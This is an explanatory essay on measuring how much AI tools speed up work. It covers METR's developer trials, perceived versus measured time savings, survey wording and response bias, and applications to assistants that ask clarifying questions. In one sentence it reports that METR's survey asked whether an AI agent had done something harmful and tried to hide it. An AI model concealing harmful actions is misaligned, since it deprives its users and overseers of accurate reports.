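The measured times in METR's trial were also self-reported. Developers logged the minutes they had actively worked on each task before and after review, and Becker and colleagues calculated the 19% from those logs. Since the developers badly misjudged how much time they had saved, their logs could be inaccurate too.

A developer can log how long a task took by noting when work started and stopped, but judging how much time AI saved also requires knowing how long the same task would have taken without it. Nobody observed that time, because each task was done only once. Suppose a task would take an hour without AI, and a developer takes 71 minutes with it and remembers that correctly. To believe that AI saved 20%, the developer must think the task would have taken 89 minutes without it, which is about 50% too long. The trial replaces that guess with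 the logged times of other tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Logs can also be wrong, but many errors cancel out when the two conditions are compared. If developers always log 10% too little, the 60 minutes become 54 and the 71 become 64, and the ratio stays the same. An error distorts the result only if it is larger in one condition, such as when developers leave out time spent waiting for the AI. Becker and colleagues checked for this using the screen recordings. For tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the logs and 25% based on the length of the recordings. Many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review, so the check mainly covers the first stage of the work, which took up most of the time.

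Users have the same difficulty when they judge whether clarifying questions saved them time, as one of Tix's participants did.

### Why working with AI felt faster

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including developers' misjudgement of how AI affected their speed. Developers could stop using AI at any time, so those who wanted to work fast should have stopped if they noticed it was slowing them down. Many kept using it, so they either didn't notice the delay or didn't mind it. Their exit estimates suggest they didn't notice, because people who knowingly accept slower work wouldn't report saving 20% of their time.

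The recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Checking and cleaning up AI code took about 9% of their time and waiting about 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI suggested, and one developer worked with AI on a problem for at least an hour before discarding everything and solving it without AI. Developers may well remember how quickly the code appeared and forget the short interruptions, though the trial didn't test this.

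Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a browser engine written in JavaScript, took part in the trial and published an account of it. One AI-allowed task, which involved writing many tests, was forecast to take an hour and took 4 hours and 20 minutes. Another was forecast to take 30 minutes and took 4 hours and 7 minutes. Denicola made a game of getting the agent to do all the repetitive work with as little help as possible, and found this more fun than typing out similar code again and again. "But I don't think it was faster," Denicola writes. The wasted time became obvious when Denicola reread the notes made after each task.

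This account suggests that people can mistake enjoyment or ease for speed. Another participant said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while a third noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, but some of them may have preferred easier work to faster work. Continued use is therefore evidence that people get something from a tool, but not that it saves them time.

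### Sample, setting and experience

The sample of sixteen developers is small and may be biased. People who rely heavily on AI had a reason not to join, since they would have had to do about half their tasks without it. Becker and colleagues say nobody raised this during recruitment, but they can't rule out that it kept some people away. One participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join a future trial for this reason.

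METR accepts much of the objection about the setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, including reasons behind the code that an AI tool couldn't know as fully. The slowdown was larger on tasks developers rated as familiar. AI may well have saved time on small new projects or in code a developer had never seen. One participant, who was using Git hooks (a way to run scripts automatically) for the first time, said the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. That is plausible, but it is another estimate made after the fact.

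Lack of practice is another possible objection, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR gave everyone a short training session, and found that developers with earlier experience slowed down about as much as those without. Developers also didn't clearly improve over their first 50 hours with the tool. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience worked about 25% faster with AI, which might suggest that the others needed more practice. But after the paper appeared, a second developer told METR that they had had over 100 hours of experience, and AI had slowed that person down. With both developers included, the effect for experienced users is roughly zero.

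Domenic had little experience with coding agents but doubts that inexperience explains much, since agents were not hard to learn. Domenic concedes that someone who used agents every day would have had more reason to write custom instructions for them, which might have helped over time. Two developers are too few to establish how much inexperience matters, and a newcomer can't easily tell what an expert would have gained.

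Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against the idea that developers were slower with AI because they did more on each task. Developers overall did write 47% more code relative to the forecast time when they had AI, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily more useful.

The recordings may also have affected the work. Domenic never got distracted, knowing that someone might watch. METR asked for recordings in both conditions, but they may have helped concentration more on tasks without AI, where developers could work without a break. Another participant passed the time on Twitter while the AI generated code. If people normally get distracted with or without AI, the trial could overstate the slowdown in everyday work.

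A single trial is also weak evidence about what a different trial would find. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the result using data on how much trials of the same question differ in medicine and economics. It puts the probability that AI slows such work down on average at 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. The 95% interval for the average effect runs from 55% less time to 193% more if results vary as much as they do in economics, and from about 29% less to 70% more if they vary as much as they do in medicine. The ranges depend heavily on these assumptions because one trial can't show how much results vary between trials.

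Most of these objections are about whether AI slows developers down in general. They matter less for the gap between estimated and measured time savings, because the estimates and measurements cover the same people using the same tools on the same projects. A developer who is bad at using an AI agent could still notice that it is slowing them down.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider its results unreliable. The basic design was the same, but the trial had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

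METR (2026) published these raw estimates, shown here with the result of the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Minutes for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 (61 to 83) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 (37 to 65) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 (51 to 65) |

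Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, disputes some people's reading of the 18% as proof of a productivity boost. The figure comes from only ten people, and both intervals for the second trial include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants and calls the trial's data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

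Developers increasingly avoided working without AI, which caused problems for the trial. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The lower pay probably made developers less willing to take that risk.

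The measured saving is too low if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts six of them to 57 minutes and the other four to 30 minutes, saving 23% of the total time. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it only applies to the tasks that developers submit. The measured saving is also too low if the people who benefit most from AI refuse to join.

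METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving. This accounts only for the direction of the bias, and chance could still have made the estimates too high. METR also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias.

It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the results. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it difficult to log their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer spends 30 minutes on a task and the agent then works alone for 20, the developer could reasonably log either 30 minutes or 50. This makes measured time less reliable than it was in the first trial, where it was more trustworthy than the participants' estimates.

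A trial of clarifying questions could have the opposite bias. If people who dislike questions drop out when they get the clarifying system, as some may have done in Tix's study, the responses of those who remain will make the system look better than it is.

### Forecasts that are too high but still informative

In its reasoning about the bias, METR assumes that developers' forecasts are related to how much AI really helps on each task, even if they are wrong on average. Developers hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, but the first trial showed that their expectations were far too high. If those expectations were unrelated to the real benefit, the missing tasks would be much like the others, and leaving them out wouldn't bias the estimate.

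In the first trial, developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Developers also had some idea of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by the size of the forecast saving. Where developers had expected to save at least a third of the time, they took about as long with AI as without it. The slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

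*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the second trial, estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% over the whole sample. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least 60 minutes, and 5% for the rest.

This is modest support, because TFD first tried the forecast saving in minutes, got odd results, and then chose a cut-off that tended to make the difference larger. The analysis also doesn't report how uncertain the two estimates are. AI can't save 60 minutes on a task unless the task would otherwise take more than an hour, so the first group contains only longer tasks. AI may have helped more with long tasks, whatever developers expected. Sorting tasks by the percentage saved, as Becker and colleagues did, largely avoids that problem.

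TFD also roughly estimates the effect of the missing data. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and resembled those that benefited most in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD stresses that this estimate deliberately leans towards a large saving and can't correct for tasks nobody observed. Still, refusals on that scale could hide a saving several times the size of the one in the data.

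Forecasts that rank tasks correctly can still lead to bad decisions. A developer who is always 40 percentage points too optimistic might expect AI to save 40% of the time on one task and 10% on another, when it actually saves nothing on the first and makes the second take 30% longer. The forecasts rank the tasks correctly, but the developer would use AI on both and lose 18 minutes for every hour the second would take without it. To decide when to use AI, the developer needs to know the size of the error, and measuring that requires timing work both with and without AI.

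Similarly, users may correctly judge that a clarifying question is more useful before a long report than before a short email, yet greatly overestimate or underestimate the minutes it saves. A study could measure these two kinds of accuracy separately by collecting users' forecasts for each request and then randomising whether the assistant asks a question.

### Measuring gains when nobody will give up AI

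Researchers can avoid refusals by asking people only to imagine working without AI. METR (2026) did this in a May questionnaire, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But this method relies on the kind of estimate that was wrong in the first trial.

METR has considered several new designs that would still measure the outcome. It could run shorter trials with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might decline to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect.

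Another option is to give everyone the same task, as METR did in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

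Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, and nobody could hold back a favourite task, so it avoids the two main reasons for distrusting the second trial. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, because the 1.8 would be the same whether Opus 4.6 had doubled people's speed or slowed them down. The figure also comes from a single task with a clear numerical target, which is very different from maintaining a large project.

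*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used company records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times to compare how their work changed. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. When firms used AI agents, one reason was that code reviews took longer and more often led to requests for changes. METR's first trial counted the developer's time, including corrections after a review, but not the reviewer's. A developer can therefore be right about saving time on a task even when extra review by colleagues offsets some of the saving.

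## A survey of how much value workers say AI adds

Developers can finish tasks faster without producing more useful work. METR tried to separate speed from value in a questionnaire that 349 technical workers completed between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed from AI, but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. None of the questions were about assistants that ask for clarification, but anyone who surveys users of those assistants will face the same wording problems.

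### Three ways to ask about value

METR defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and asked about it in three ways.

| Question | What respondents had to estimate | Answer if AI doubles a person's value |
|---|---|---|
| Months | How many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of last month's work | 2 |
| Copies | How many people with the same skills and knowledge, but no AI, their team would need to replace them | 2 |
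| Fraction | What share of the value they would have delivered without AI | One half |

The months and fraction questions were meant to be equivalent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match one month's work with it should have delivered about half the value in one month without it. But the answers to the two questions differed noticeably, which surprised METR. METR had also expected the copies question to produce higher numbers than the months question, because people who share a job lose time coordinating, but the answers didn't clearly show this.

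Some of the mismatch could be reasonable, because the gain in time can differ from the gain in value. Suppose an analyst completes ten tasks a month with AI and would complete only the five most important without it. Doing all ten without AI would take two months, a gain of 2x. But if those five tasks carry 60% of the value, the analyst would deliver 60% of the value in one month without AI, which implies a gain of 1.7x. Other respondents may have been guessing, and guessed differently when the question changed.

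Taking the mean of the answers can produce a similar gap. If two people answer 2 months and 10 months, the mean gain is 6x. If consistent, they would answer one half and one tenth to the fraction question, which average to 30% and imply a gain of only 3.3x. METR reported medians, which largely avoid this problem, so the difference between the results for its wordings has another cause.

### How speed can rise more than value

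METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. The academic therefore does 36 hours of ordinary research plus a website that would have taken 120 hours. The total is 156 hours of work, a 3.9-fold gain in speed.

If the website is worth as much as eight hours of research, the week's work is worth 44 hours of research instead of 40, so its value has risen only 1.1-fold. An academic could accurately report working 3.9 times as fast, but most of that figure comes from a website they would never have built by hand, and AI hasn't sped up the research they were already doing.

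In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) puts these quantities in order, using "uplift" for the factor by which AI improves something:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are those a person would do without AI, and new tasks are those they choose when they have it. In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value is between the two.

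The range widens when AI speeds up one kind of work much more than another. In a second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document always takes an hour. Value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. The uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks accordingly. Developers in METR's earlier trial misjudged its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, which gives reason to doubt this assumption. If the academic's website is worth only two hours of research, the week's value has fallen by 5% while measured speed has nearly quadrupled. People may take on such work because they enjoy it. In a July note, METR (2026) considers the possibility that some of the additional code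 Anthropic's researchers write adds nothing to their research, and that they write it because coding with AI is fun.

METR had expected people to report an even larger gap between speed and value. The gap may have been smaller than expected because some respondents thought about speed when answering the value questions.

### Last year and next year

METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and the future. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027.

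METR notes that the 1.3x figure is consistent with what developers in its first trial believed in early 2025, when AI was actually slowing them down. The survey covered different people and a wider range of work, and many of them may really have gained from AI in early 2025. But the fact that their answers match the developers' mistaken belief is not evidence that they did.

People don't generally keep records of how much value AI adds to their work, so respondents may have estimated the value a year ago by starting from their present answer and lowering it because they know the tools have improved. The reported rise from 1.3x to 2x would then partly reflect common knowledge about AI progress.

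Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks employees what percentage of their work involved AI tools 12 months earlier. Remembering this is easier than imagining how the work would have gone without AI. But employees choose from bands 20 percentage points wide, so a rise from 22% to 38% stays within one band and doesn't register, while a rise from 38% to 42% does.

METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether the value respondents report in 2027 matches the 2.5x they predicted. The two numbers could match even if respondents consistently overrate AI, because both would be too high.

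### What the consistency checks can establish

METR found moderate correlations between the answers to its value questions. It also gave respondents points for suspicious answers, such as reporting more experience with AI agents than with language models in general, and removed those with more than five points. This removed 10 of 359 people (3%), although about two thirds gave at least one suspicious answer.

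The limit was lenient. Someone who answered 20 months, two copies and one fifth of the value would imply gains of 20x, 2x and 5x. Those answers earn four points, so the person would stay in the sample if nothing else looked wrong. METR reports that a stricter or looser limit hardly changes most of its main results but can change the median for speed.

Answers can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate. If AI made everyone 1.2 times as valuable but everyone reported 2x on all three questions, the answers would match exactly and all be too high. METR acknowledges that people answering several similar questions in one sitting may also guess that someone will compare their answers, and adjust them to match.

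### Who answered

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR also recruited through its staff's professional networks and the social network X. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each.

A response rate this low can badly distort the result. Suppose a researcher emails 100 enthusiasts who would report a 3x gain and 900 other people who would report 1.2x. If ten people from each group reply, the response rate is 2% and the mean reported gain is 2.1x, but the mean for all 1,000 is 1.4x. Emailing 100,000 people would narrow the margin of error without correcting the overestimate. If sceptics were keener to reply, the survey would instead understate the gain. METR suspects that people who have thought a lot about AI or hold unusual views were more likely to finish its survey, which could push the result either way.

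METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR offers four explanations. Its staff know about the gap between estimated and measured savings in the earlier trial, so they may have answered more accurately, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

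Response bias could also contribute. METR's staff were far more likely to respond than the people it emailed, so a larger share of the staff answers probably came from people with no strong feelings about AI. A researcher could test whether knowing about the trial matters by telling a random half of outside respondents its result before they answer. Lower answers from that half would show that knowing the result affects what people report, but researchers would have to measure the actual gain to learn which half was closer to the truth.

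### Tenfold claims and the price of a month without AI

Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR examined each case in detail. It could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two others, because what they said AI agents had done for them didn't fit its sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

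The review confirmed none of the seven claims, but it was informal, the reviewers could see each person's answers, and some valuable work may never become public. It is also weak evidence about the typical respondent, because replacing all seven answers with 1x would barely change a median based on 349 people.

METR also asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, which it calls willingness to accept. The median answer was 29% of salary. This seems to be evidence of large gains, since few people would pay so much for something useless.

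But METR considers this weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, and some respondents named more than their salary, which Claude Opus 4.6 had estimated from their employer and location. Employees also don't receive most of the value they produce. If AI doubles someone's value to a company but their wage stays the same, they might give up very little of that wage to keep using AI. Someone else might pay a lot because AI makes the job more pleasant, even if it adds no value. METR suggests taking away some respondents' access for a month and asking employers what they would pay.

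### Perceived and objective results across many studies

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants. They extracted 167 results from the 27 that explicitly studied productivity and classified each as positive, neutral, negative or mixed. The table sorts these results twice, by what researchers measured and by how they reported it.

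| Kind of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By measure** | | | | | |
| Perceived | 64 (71%) | 15 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
| Objective | 42 (55%) | 23 | 11 | 1 | 77 |
| **By form of report** | | | | | |
| Tendency stated by the researchers | 44 (81%) | 3 | 7 | 0 | 54 |
| Shares of responses | 21 (57%) | 11 | 0 | 5 | 37 |
| Statistical test | 41 (54%) | 24 | 10 | 1 | 76 |

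Perceived results were positive 17 percentage points more often than objective ones. The margin of error would be about 15 points if all the results were independent, but it is wider because many come from the same papers. Wittig and colleagues call their tests exploratory for this reason.

The perceived and objective results often come from different studies of different tools and tasks, so the counts don't show that individual developers overrate AI. The way results were classified could also explain the lower share for statistical tests. Wittig and colleagues used statistical significance to decide the direction of tested results, so a real benefit would count as neutral if the study was too small to detect it. Tendencies that researchers described without testing didn't have to meet that standard.

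Questionnaire wording probably also explains part of the difference. Wittig and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have become slower. Tix's survey items were leading, but this item has a different fault, because even a frank respondent can't use it to report becoming slower.

Developers can also underestimate their gains from AI. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were 55.8% faster than those without it, and participants underestimated the gain. Researchers therefore can't correct survey results by subtracting a fixed amount for overestimation.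 METR adds that most relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most surveys came later, so higher survey figures may partly reflect better tools.

### Why surveys are still worth running

Surveys are cheap, easy for a company to run among its own staff, and can cover far more kinds of work than a trial. Trials that compare work with and without AI are likely to become more expensive, because the extra work needed to complete tasks without AI grows as the tools improve. METR also asked in its survey about things a timed trial would miss, such as whether an AI agent had done something harmful and tried to hide it.

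Surveys reach people who would refuse to join a trial. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber (METR, 2026). Someone who feels that way may turn down a trial but still fill in a half-hour questionnaire. However, such people may also find it hardest to estimate their gain from AI, since they have little recent experience of working without it.

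Researchers can compensate for some of these weaknesses by combining surveys with other evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by a METR team of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team used employee surveys, about 15 interviews, and internal data on staffing, computing power and model performance. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, so the performance data left plenty of uncertainty too.

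### Asking about one task

Suppose a company tries to find out whether its assistant's clarifying questions help by asking users, "How much more productive does this assistant make you?" Some users will think of speed and others of value, and both groups' answers will cover everything the assistant does, not only its questions. If the assistant saves someone 30 minutes on a report without asking questions and 33 minutes when it asks them, an accurate answer would be 33 minutes, but the questions account for only three of those.

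A better survey question would specify the quantity, the comparison, the period and the task. Just after a user finishes a report, the company could ask, "Think of the time from your first message until you had a report you could use. Without the assistant's questions, would this report have taken you more time, less time or about the same? By how many minutes?" The user then compares the assistant with and without its questions on a task they remember well, and can say that the questions wasted their time.

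The company should ask separately how well the report serves its purpose, because a report produced faster may be worse. It could also ask whether the user would have requested the report without an assistant. That would identify cases like the academic's website, where a large time saving may mean little.

Survey results also depend on the answer options and on how responses are counted. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. In a survey of 20 people, that mistake would shift the result by five percentage points. A company surveying its users should invite a random sample, keep the questionnaire short, and publish how many people didn't respond.

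Users still have to imagine how long the report would have taken without the clarifying questions. The company can avoid this by turning the questions off for a random share of requests and asking everyone only how many minutes they spent.
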